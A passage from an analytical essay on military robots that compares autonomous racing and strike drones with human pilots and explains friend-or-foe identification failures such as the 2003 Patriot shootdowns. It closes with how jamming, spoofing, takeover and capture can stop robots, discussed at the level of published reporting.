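*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between three human champions and Swift, a drone that flew itself. Each race was three laps of seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. An evenly matched drone would win at least 15 of 25 about one time in five, so the score alone is weak evidence that Swift was the better racer.

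The evidence that Swift was faster is stronger. It recorded the fastest race time by half a second, and of its ten losses, only two came from flying slower, while eight came from hitting a gate or its opponent. Swift took 40 milliseconds to act on what it sensed, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 3.6 metres in those extra 180 milliseconds.

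Swift used only its own sensors during the races, but it had a map of the course. The researchers had also flown it on the same track beforehand, while external motion-capture cameras recorded its position very precisely, and had used the recordings to correct their simulator. A military drone flying down an unfamiliar street would have neither the map nor the recordings. Swift also had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks even when it was well ahead, whereas the human pilots could slow down. The pilots could also carry on after a crash if their drone still worked, which Swift had never learned to do.

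In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human champions in consecutive knockout races at a tournament in Abu Dhabi. The drone navigated with one camera and a motion sensor. The organisers did not use motion capture or let teams measure the course precisely. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone reached 100 kilometres per hour.

None of the three humans who raced the Delft drone recorded a finishing time. The drone did not record one in the final either, so it presumably won by getting farther around the course. It finished its other two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human finish in the tournament was 19.14. The gap is large, even if some pilots slowed down once their opponents were out. The Delft drone outraced the champions, but autonomous drones as a group did not, since two other teams' drones lost to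 humans in the quarter-finals without finishing.

The Delft drone also depended on a predictable environment. Bahnam and colleagues say that it compared its camera images with a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported that it had no preloaded map. Its software relied on the gates being rectangular, whereas people adapt to new shapes without training. The drone could not detect others, and in a separate race between four autonomous drones it caught up with slower ones and flew into one.

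The drone was less reliable when it flew faster. One of the faster versions of its control software completed 5 of 7 flights, while a slower one completed 38 of 43. A racing team can risk a failed flight to gain speed, but an army sending a drone over its own troops would probably want the slower version.

In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result for the machine in an arena without outside tracking. They fitted the human's drone with lead-filled copies of the computer and camera so that both drones weighed the same. The human won the head-to-head contest, and his best lap took 5.04 seconds to the machine's 5.60. They also list a 2024 comparison in which the machine had outside tracking during flight. Its best lap took 3.20 seconds and the human's took 6.04. The courses and pilots differed between the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but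 it suggests that exact position data gives a machine a great advantage.

In January 2026 a human again beat an autonomous drone, this time in Abu Dhabi. MinChan Kim and a drone from TII Racing, a team at the Technology Innovation Institute, had won four races each when the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover, according to *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), the organisers' press release carried by ITWeb. An Arabic report in the Khaleej Times adds that Kim often let the drone lead early and waited for it to make a mistake. Aaesha AlShehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told the newspaper that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from a nearby aircraft could make the drone lose control. In a race between four autonomous drones the same day, two hit gates almost immediately and a third spun off course.

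These contests show that machines can match champion pilots and sometimes beat them at flying a known course quickly. They also show that machines can collide with unexpected obstacles. In a race, a collision might lose the team a trophy, but on a battlefield, where other people are trying to cause collisions, it could leave a squad without its only supply of ammunition.

### Hit rates for strike drones

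A strike drone's hit rate is a closer measure of combat performance than a lap time. Some drones can lock onto a target an operator has chosen and fly the last stretch themselves, which helps when jamming cuts the video link. These drones are semi-autonomous, though people often call them AI-guided.

A drone's hit rate depends on which attempts are counted. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and loses half of them on the way. The software locks onto a target in 40 of the 50 that arrive, and 32 of those hit. The hit rate is 80% of lock-ons, 64% of arrivals or 32% of launches. A manufacturer has good reason to advertise the 80%, but the army paid for all 100 drones. A fair comparison with human pilots would count the same attempts for both, against similar targets and under the same jamming.

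The Pentagon's 2026 contest for cheap attack drones ranked drones against one another to decide which companies would receive purchase orders. It did not compare software with human pilots, so it cannot show which performs better. In the second round, Gauntlet II, Perennial Autonomy scored 80.1 points for long-range strikes, 9.2 more than its nearest rival, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. Those points are not a hit rate.

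The rankings also raise doubts about how well such tests predict performance in war. Four entrants with direct ties to Ukrainian drone makers missed the top five in both categories, although one of them had won an order in the first round. A British company had won that round with a Ukrainian-designed drone. The four may have brought poor entries, or the test may have rewarded qualities that matter less at the front.

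### How numbers can make up for skill

A side with worse machines can win by having more of them. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how many more it would need if every fighter could shoot at any fighter on the other side.

Let R be the number of robots and S the number of soldiers. Each robot puts soldiers out of action at a rate r, and each soldier destroys robots at a rate s. The two sides then shrink as follows:

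dS/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −sS

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant throughout the fight:

sS² − rR² = constant

The sides are evenly matched when rR² = sS². A side's fighting strength is therefore its individual effectiveness times the square of its numbers, a result known as Lanchester's square law. Numbers are squared because a larger side shoots more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

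If robots are half as effective as soldiers, r is half of s, and matching 100 soldiers requires R² = 2 × 100², or about 141 robots. An army of 200 robots would destroy the 100 soldiers and still have about 141 robots left, so doubling the army's numbers more than makes up for halving its effectiveness.

Lanchester also described a linear law for fights in which extra numbers cannot concentrate their fire. In a tunnel where only the leading pair can fight, for example, strength is effectiveness times numbers, without the square. The difference is large when the machines are bad:

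| Effectiveness of one robot compared with one soldier | Robots needed to match 100 soldiers, square law | Robots needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 141 | 200 |
| A quarter | 200 | 400 |
| A tenth | 316 | 1,000 |

Under the square law, robots half as effective as soldiers save money if each costs less than about 71% of what a soldier costs. Under the linear law, the limit is 50%. These limits don't count the value of saving soldiers' lives, which is the main reason to buy the robots.

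It also leaves out the operators. If each remote-controlled robot needs its own operator, replacing 100 soldiers with 141 robots takes 141 people. Those people may be much safer than infantry, but the robots help with the army's shortage of people only if one operator can run several of them.

Lanchester's assumptions rarely hold in real battles. He assumed that everyone could see and reach the enemy, but in parts of Ukraine a dozen soldiers are spread over several kilometres of front. He also assumed that shooters switch to a new target as soon as the old one falls, but a drone crew may waste several attacks on a robot that is already disabled. His equations leave out cover, reinforcements and ammunition supply. They also leave out retreat, although real units usually withdraw or surrender long before the last soldier falls.

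The assumption that fits robots worst is that their effectiveness stays constant. If jamming stops all of them at once, r falls to zero, and no number of machines is enough. Robots can also face an enemy their weapons are poorly suited to. In the Russian account of the attack by 28 robots near Lyman, aerial drones destroyed ground vehicles armed mostly with anti-tank grenade launchers. These launchers are little use against small aircraft, so sending twice as many vehicles would have given the drones more targets.

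Effectiveness also depends on the rest of the force. Ryan describes how, before and during Operation Vivaldi, the Ukrainian corps reorganised its command, struck Russian fuel pipelines and supply depots, and set up radio beacons so that its drones could navigate through jamming. These measures probably all made the robots more effective, so the outcome doesn't establish a value for r, and another army that bought the same vehicles might not get the same results.

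The square law is still useful for showing that robots can threaten soldiers without matching them one for one, if the robots are cheap and can concentrate their fire. People in this debate often assume otherwise.

### The case that robots will surpass infantry

Supporters of robot infantry can point first to reaction time. The machine's advantage in the racing results was almost a fifth of a second, which could decide who fires first in a close gunfight.

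A machine has no fear, so a commander can send it across open ground to draw fire that reveals where defenders are hiding. Soldiers sometimes do this, but few commanders will order it often. Falco's success against Banger suggests that tactics too dangerous for people could be effective as well as shocking.

Factories can also replace robots much faster than a country can raise and train young adults. Ryan reports that President Zelenskyy ordered the supply of 50,000 ground robots in April 2026. The order doesn't guarantee delivery, but no government could get 50,000 more experienced infantrymen by the end of the year just by ordering them.

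In the long run, robots' most important advantage may be that they can share what they learn. An army can copy better software into every compatible robot, and it can keep using a robot's recordings after the enemy has destroyed the machine. An experienced soldier has to train others one group at a time, and anything he hasn't taught them is lost when he dies. Development can also be quick. Lockheed says it integrated its AI programs with the X-62A and tested them on the ground in three months.

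The trend in racing supports this. Bahnam and colleagues report that autonomous drones at early competitions reached a top speed of 0.6 metres per second in 2016 and 2.5 in 2019. Drones at a better-funded contest in 2019 reached 9.2, Swift flew at about 22 in 2022, and the Delft drone reached 28 in 2025. The courses and aircraft changed over that time, but the 2016 drones were far too slow to challenge the human champions.

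These advantages reinforce one another across a whole force. If robots are cheap, fearless and improving together, an army can lose many of them while it learns how to use them. It needs enough robots to make it too dangerous for enemy infantry to stay where they are, even if no robot can do everything an infantryman does.

### The case that they will not

A racecourse has a few identical gates in known places, while a ruined street has smoke, hanging wires, broken glass, and doorways that may or may not be passable. Infantry have to recognise a threat when they can see only a boot or a rifle barrel, and reacting in 40 milliseconds does not help a machine that has not recognised what it is looking at.

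An enemy also tries to deceive, whereas the gates in Abu Dhabi did not move or change appearance. Soldiers use decoys, abandon positions to lure attackers in, and learn how an opponent behaves. Kim gained from doing something similar in a sport with strict rules. Shared learning makes deception more dangerous, since robots with the same software will tend to fall for the same trick. A company of soldiers also has common habits, but somebody in it may become suspicious.

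Infantry improvise all the time. They use a door as a stretcher, find another way in when a stairwell collapses, or abandon the plan when the village doesn't match the map. A racing drone that cannot recover after touching a gate has failed at a much simpler kind of improvisation.

The biggest gap between the tests and a soldier's job is dealing with people. Soldiers accept surrenders, question villagers, calm crowds and persuade frightened people to leave a cellar. Engineers have fewer ways to measure progress on these tasks because they have no simple score, such as a lap time. A robot that did them badly could win every firefight in a town and still leave its army unable to control the place.

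Critics weaken this case when they treat current failures as permanent. Swift's designers needed motion capture to prepare for a race, and less than three years later the Delft drone won a tournament without it. Engineers can collect images in different light and train drones to avoid one another. This sort of work tends to overcome obstacles that stay the same.

The sceptics' better argument is that the enemy will change its methods each time the robot improves. Robots will surpass infantry at a mission only if their owners can correct weaknesses faster than opponents find new ones. That favours robots in simple settings, such as guarding an open field, where an attacker has few ways to surprise them and reaction time may decide the fight. People have the advantage in a town full of civilians, where reaction time is unlikely to be decisive.

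### Evidence that would decide it

Armies could test robots on whole missions in exercises, where soldiers already wear laser equipment that records hits. An army could give robot units and infantry units the same objective, on ground that neither has seen, and let the opposing force use jamming and decoys. Referees would count completed missions and losses, and record what happened to actors playing prisoners and civilians. The robots' operators and repair crews should take part too, so that the opposing force can attack them.

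A test needs about 200 contests to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a machine that wins 60% of the time from an evenly matched one, at the usual 5% significance level. Swift's 25 races and Banger's five dogfights are far too few to detect small differences, although Banger's five losses out of five are hard to attribute to bad luck.

The opponents should also have many rounds to learn. A robot unit might win the first ten exercises because nobody has met it before, then lose most of the next ten. If it kept winning after the opponents had studied it, captured one of its robots and taken it apart, the argument from deception would be much weaker.

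An army could settle the question for strike drones at the front by using one model of drone, switching on its automatic guidance for a random half of launches, and comparing hits per launch. The same pilots would fly both halves against the same kinds of target. For fighter jets, the useful result would be a published score against pilots who are trying to win, with several aircraft on each side, each relying on its own sensors.

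Evidence about forces has to come from longer campaigns. It would compare sectors that rely heavily on robots with similar sectors that do not, measuring ground held, money spent and people killed or wounded. The comparison would have to include lost machines and everyone needed to keep the rest running. If a sector with far fewer soldiers held out for months against determined attacks, at a cost its government could sustain, robots would have outperformed infantry there, even if each robot was a worse fighter than the person it replaced.

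## Telling friend from enemy

Fast reactions and good aim make a robot more dangerous to whatever it fires at, including its own side. Before the robot fires, it or its operator has to work out which side each contact (any object the sensors pick up) belongs to. Cooperative identification depends on the contact sending a signal that identifies it, usually by radio. Non-cooperative identification uses what an observer can measure without the contact's help, such as its shape, heat, movement, uniform or position.

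### Asking for a coded reply

The usual cooperative method is identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ground or in an aircraft sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the object being identified replies with a code. In 2003 all coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Mode 4 is encrypted, so an enemy would find it much harder to fake.

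A correct IFF reply is good evidence that a contact is a friend, but a missing reply doesn't show that it is an enemy. A broken transponder, or one switched off by accident, can be enough to cause friendly fire, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* pointed out. A friend's reply may also be missing because the interrogator lacks the right codes or a hill blocks the signal. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that a missing reply is "not a basis to engage". A pilot who gets no friendly answer should go and look at the other aircraft, and fire only if it shows hostile intent.

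Infantry and cheap drones seldom carry transponders. The equipment adds cost and weight and drains the battery. The enemy can also trace a transponder's radio reply to its sender, and soldiers near the front survive largely by staying hidden. If an army gave codes to 100,000 soldiers and drones, the enemy would capture some of the codes every week. Defenders often have no way to ask for a code either. DefenseMirror's *Drone Fratricide Witnessed Over Ukraine* reports that both sides increasingly rely on drone detectors and jammers with no built-in way to tell their own drones from the enemy's.

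### Judging by appearance

If a robot gets no reply to an identification signal, it has to rely on its cameras and other sensors. Image-recognition software can learn from labelled pictures to tell a tank from a truck. Telling a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one is harder, because both armies use Soviet designs and repair and reuse captured vehicles. They also fly many of the same Chinese quadcopters. Nets, mud and improvised anti-drone cages cover whatever markings a vehicle has.

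Soldiers on both sides wear similar camouflage, so they wrap coloured tape around their arms and helmets. Tape falls off, a thermal camera doesn't show its colour, and anyone can buy it. Units also change colours when they think the enemy has copied them, and software trained on pictures of the old colour would then misread the new one. If an alliance changes, a friendly vehicle can become an enemy one, or the reverse, while looking the same.

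Position and movement help more. A vehicle that drives out of the enemy's lines probably belongs to the enemy, but it may be a friendly patrol returning. Where small groups slip past each other's positions, as in parts of Ukraine, there is no clear front line to judge by.

### Why most alarms can be false

If friends greatly outnumber enemies, most of the contacts a system flags as enemies can be friends, even if it makes few mistakes. Suppose it detects 1,000 contacts, of which 950 are friends, and it wrongly flags 1% of the friends and correctly flags 95% of the enemies. On average it flags 9.5 friends and 47.5 enemies, so about one flagged contact in six is a friend. If 995 of the contacts were friends, it would flag about 10 friends and 5 enemies.

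The general formula uses F for the number of friends, E for the number of enemies, a for the share of friends wrongly flagged and d for the share of enemies caught:

share of flagged contacts that are friends = aF / (aF + dE)

The accuracy of the system is the same in every row below, and only the mix of contacts changes:

| Friends | Enemies | Friends flagged | Enemies flagged | Friends as a share of all flagged |
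|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 475 | 1% |
| 950 | 50 | 9.5 | 47.5 | 17% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 98% |

The ratio in the last row comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, US Patriot air-defence batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile in its review of Patriot's performance. The ratio understates the difficulty, because many batteries could detect the same aircraft, and the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

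Patriot had a much lower false-alarm rate than the imaginary system in the table. It shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But those two made up 18% of its eleven engagements, a share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. (*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?*, from 2004, gives a higher count, three out of 12, which seems to include an incident in which a US jet fired on a Patriot battery.) Because enemies were much rarer than in the table's second row, Patriot's false-alarm rate of 0.005% per flight produced nearly the same proportion of friendly targets as that row's rate of 1%.

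### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and a US Patriot battery tracked it. The battery's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. It displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent the Tornado an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

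The RAF's board of inquiry found IFF faults in both the Tornado and the battery. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying home with a failed transponder, but the aircrew would have needed to know it had failed. The battery could interrogate in Mode 4 but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft were using.

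The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it chose targets without people. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

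The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and the board thought they should have matched the much narrower threat from Iraq. The army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American inquiry found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

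On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had misidentified his jet as an incoming Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated launch procedures, but the published summary of the inquiry did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft. On 25 March, a US F-16 pilot had mistaken a friendly Patriot battery for an enemy one. The jet fired on the battery's radar after the battery targeted it, FlightGlobal (2004) reported.

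A television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit said that its operators saw nonexistent missiles on their screens and that the system displayed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. The army had known about part of the problem for years. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted in a briefing that too small a share of aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises. The Defense Science Board found that the Mode 4 identification system had "performed very poorly" and that air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks much better than skies with many friendly aircraft.

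A ban on attacking a type of target protects it only if the system can recognise that type. Patriot already had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, but its crews fired on the two aircraft because they mistook them for missiles. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, argued at the time that there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane because Iraq's air force was grounded, but a rule to that effect would not have saved either aircraft.

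### Three American jets over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase many readers took to mean ground-based missiles. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said the general consensus pointed to a Patriot battery, and used the incident to warn about automated weapons.

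Most later reporting suggests that a human pilot fired on the jets. The Wall Street Journal's sources said one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the three jets, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). In May, Air Force Times (2026) also identified the attacker as a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The former pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine inferred from the crews' survival that heat-seeking missiles had hit the jets from behind. If so, the attacker was probably close enough to see the jets before firing, and an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

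But the official account still gives few details. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, called the report of a single F/A-18 uncorroborated. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without naming who shot them down. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, noted in September that public information did not fully explain the misidentification. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es had their IFF on.

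The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous. A day earlier, an Iranian drone that no radar detected had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). In June, Iranian state television interviewed pilots who said they had bombed a US base in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 jets and caused the confusion that led to the shootdowns. They had an obvious motive to take credit, but if they were there, the Kuwaiti pilot was right that enemy jets were nearby and only misidentified which jets they were.

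### Ukrainian troops and their own drones

Ukrainian soldiers often destroy friendly drones, sometimes on purpose. The news agency UNIAN, relaying Business Insider interviews, describes troops who shoot at any drone they see or jam every radio-controlled drone nearby. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, and soldiers cut those cables with scissors, knives or their hands. One man said everyone in his unit carried scissors for this. Mykyta Rozhkov, of the drone maker Frontline Robotics, called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, though nobody has published a total.

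Jamming affects both sides' drones when they use the same frequencies. Dimko Zhluktenko, a drone operator, told Business Insider that this often happens with large reconnaissance drones, such as Ukraine's Shark and Russia's Zala. Crews who use drones to hunt other drones have very little time to identify the ones they find, radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov says in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*.

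Russian troops have the same trouble. *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"* reports a Ukrainian military spokesman's claim, citing intercepted messages, that Russian troops shoot down one in six of their own drones. An enemy's spokesman is a poor source for such an exact number. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, which cites a Ukrainian outlet, adds that fire teams often don't know the flight paths of friendly drones, and that some soldiers pass off the drones they shoot down as Ukrainian to collect a reward.

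Shooting first is often sensible here. Rozhkov said that if something looks like a drone and is flying at you from less than 100 metres away, it may be better to shoot it down. Let p be the probability that a contact is an enemy, L the cost of letting an enemy through and C the cost of destroying a friend. Firing makes sense when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

If letting an enemy drone through is 100 times as bad as shooting down a friendly one, a soldier should fire whenever the chance that a drone is hostile exceeds about 1%. But if shooting down a friendly crewed aircraft would be as bad as letting an enemy missile through, the soldier should fire only when the target is more likely to be hostile than friendly.

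This problem has affected ground robots less so far. A manager at DevDroid, which makes them, knew of some accidents but did not think that Ukrainian soldiers were deliberately shooting at its machines because they mistook them for Russian ones. That could change if Russia used many more armed robots. A soldier who saw a vehicle with a machine gun coming toward his trench would then have as little reason to wait before shooting as he now has with a drone.

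### The drone that nobody identified

Besides firing on its own side, a defender can mistake an enemy for a friend and fail to fire. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024), citing two anonymous officials, reported in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* that defenders might have confused the attacking drone with an American one returning at the same time.

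The army's investigation found instead that nobody had properly assessed an unknown object on the radar, let alone concluded that it was friendly. Stars and Stripes (2025), which carried the Washington Post's account, reports that the object appeared about four minutes before the explosion, while the crew and their surveillance camera were following the friendly drone as it landed. Crew members recalled two objects that they had taken for birds or thought too distant to matter. Investigators criticised the crew for failing to "interrogate or assess" the aircraft, even though the base had been warned of a possible drone attack some 90 minutes earlier.

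The radars also could not show whether an object was a drone, and superiors had refused requests for a better radar and for a system to shoot drones down. The crew were exhausted and unsure who could order everyone to take cover. The attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with the landing, using a friendly aircraft as a distraction without having to imitate one.

### Are machines worse at this than people?

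These cases do not show that machines are worse than people. A fair comparison would give both the same contacts, information and time. Patriot's record can be expressed as a rate per flight, but nobody has counted the friendly aircraft that Kuwaiti pilots saw and left alone.

In the same weeks as the Patriot shootdowns, two mistakes by people killed three people on their own side, as many as the shootdowns did. According to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another Challenger 2 outside Basra on 25 March 2003, killing two soldiers. Three days later, a US A-10 attack aircraft hit a British vehicle and killed one person.

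Even in the Patriot errors, the machine was only part of the cause. The computer classified the Tornado as a missile, but engineers had written the criteria, the army had sent the battery to war without its communications equipment, and a human crew launched. The Cove, an Australian Army site, concluded from the case that automatic systems "work within the parameters given to them". People and equipment also both contributed when the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators blamed rushed training and failed equipment, and found the loss entirely avoidable.

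Machines have advantages at parts of the job. Software could have examined every track at Tower 22 without getting tired or being distracted by the landing. But with those radars, it would have had trouble telling drones from birds, and the crew might have learned to ignore it after hundreds of false alarms from birds.

A person's main advantage is that they can notice when a label makes no sense. An officer who knew that a pair of Tornados was due home might have wondered why a missile was following the same route. But noticing this takes information and time, and the Patriot crew had little of either. It also takes permission to doubt the machine. A psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve.

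Machines running the same software can also all make the same mistake, but people repeat mistakes too. If the reports from Kuwait are right, one pilot made the same mistake three times within minutes.

The outlook for armed ground robots is worse than the Patriot record suggests. Patriot had to distinguish ballistic missiles from aircraft, which fly very differently, and most friendly aircraft carried transponders. A robot in a ruined village would have to sort men in muddy camouflage who carry no transponders, some of whom may be civilians or trying to surrender. Results from air defence don't justify expecting it to make only one mistake in 20,000.

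### Remedies and what they cost

A robot with a shared map of friendly positions doesn't have to recognise its own side. The Ukrainian army's DELTA system has a layer for tracking friendly drones, and operators also message neighbouring units the time and direction of each flight. But positions go out of date. A drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 600 metres in 30 seconds. The units whose positions matter most are often cut off by jamming or keeping radio silence. A complete map would also be very valuable to an enemy who could read it.

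A coded beacon gives more up-to-date information. After losing the Tornado, the RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. Those fixes are easy on a jet, but soldiers would need a small beacon that replies only to a correctly coded signal and transmits as briefly as possible. Even then, each reply might reveal a hidden position, and the army would have to replace codes whenever a beacon went missing. If nearly all friendly soldiers carry beacons, operators will also start to treat silence as proof of an enemy, putting a soldier whose battery has died in more danger than before.

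Geographic limits don't require a weapon to tell friend from enemy. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, and the army briefing proposed safe areas. Both make friendly movements more predictable, which helps the enemy, and they protect friendly forces only if planners coordinate them. The Tornado followed the published height and speed for its return, but whoever wrote the procedure had not considered where the Patriots were.

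An army can also mark out an area in which a weapon may attack anything. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying New Scientist, describes a Ukrainian test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered. The manufacturer says they killed two Russian soldiers. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and this was a one-off test. The drones did not have to tell Russians from Ukrainians if no Ukrainians were there, but the method is only as reliable as the information about who is in the area. It does not protect a Ukrainian scout who has lost his way, or anyone else there who isn't a Russian soldier.

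Engineers can narrow the criteria for identifying a target as an enemy, as the RAF board wanted. Patriot's broad definition of an anti-radiation missile gave it the best chance of catching an unfamiliar one. A definition based on Iraq's known weapons would have caused fewer false alarms, but it might have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

The most popular remedy is to have a person confirm each target. In the table's example of 4,000 friends and one enemy, an operator who rejects 90% of the false alarms and approves 95% of the real ones would cut the number of friends marked for attack from 40 to four. But about four in five of the approved targets would still be friends. The calculation also assumes that the operator can check the computer's symbol against independent evidence, such as a camera image or a call to a neighbouring unit, which an operator who sees only the symbol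 cannot do.

Confirmation also takes time and, for a robot far from its operator, a working link. In a heavy missile attack, a crew that stopped to phone about each target would be overwhelmed, which is why Patriot had automatic procedures. The Defense Science Board still wanted more operator control, and expected it to require new software, displays and training. Ground robots move slowly enough that an operator can often take a few seconds to look again, unless the robot is under fire or the link is down.

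## How an enemy can stop, take over, capture or copy a robot

An army can lose control even of a robot that tells friend from enemy perfectly. Critics tend to call every such loss hacking. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Robot soldiers can’t replace human soldiers* makes the usual argument that robots "could be hacked and turned against their own side". It adds that a few lines of code could turn a whole network of robots, while a few traitors among human soldiers would not turn the rest of the army.

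That picture mixes four events: jamming, takeover, physical capture and spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real.

| Event | What the enemy needs | What the enemy gains | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A strong enough transmitter on the right frequency | The robot loses its orders or its position | Routine in Ukraine |
| Spoofing | A convincing imitation of a signal, usually satellite navigation | The robot goes to the wrong place | Regular against long-range drones, but hard to count |
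| Takeover | A way past the robot's checks on its orders | Command of the robot | Shown by researchers on commercial robots; few well-documented cases in war |
| Physical capture | Someone who can reach the robot | The hardware, and perhaps its software and keys | Wrecks are common; documented reuse in combat is rare |

### Jamming, spoofing and switching off

A jammer needs no secret codes. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it travels, so a weak transmitter nearby can drown out a strong one far away. If the operator transmits with power P from a distance D, and the jammer with power p from a distance d, then at the robot

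jamming strength / control strength = (p / P) × (D / d)²

If the operator and the jammer have equal transmitters, a robot 10 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer receives the jamming 100 times more strongly than its orders. An attacking robot moves away from its operator and toward the enemy, so its link gets worse as it nears the target. The Lowy Institute reports that Ukrainian crews use backup radios and airborne relays to partly offset this.

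*Engines of war*, an article on AI in Ukraine, cites an estimate that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and where the target is. Jamming accounts for an unknown share of these failures. Figures for Russia's long-range Shahed drones, propeller-driven flying bombs of Iranian design, separate jamming from other causes more clearly. On 2 October 2024 Russia launched 105 of them. Ukraine's air force said it shot down 78 and that electronic interference sent another 23 (22%) astray. Over October and November that share rose to 45%, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. These figures include decoys and come from the defender, which cannot always tell a jammed drone from one that broke down.

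Some of those drones were probably spoofed. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) describes false navigation signals that make some Shaheds land. The signals give the autopilot a wrong position, which lets the Ukrainians change the drone's course. They cannot send it commands, so this is not the takeover that the title suggests.

The Institute for Science and International Security reported in December 2025 that Russia had responded with 16-element antennas, which can weaken signals from a jammer's direction. Russia has also added cameras and modems so that crews can steer around air defences in flight, but the modems give Ukraine another link to jam.

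An enemy can also stop robots without interfering with any signal. According to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), Russian forces hunt the people who fly Ukraine's drones and try to push them back so that their aircraft cannot reach as far. Companies can stop robots too. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, judged that the block was already degrading Russian attacks on distant supply routes, but did not expect it to end attacks closer to the front. Russian forces looked for substitutes such as mesh networks, in which each radio passes messages on to the next.

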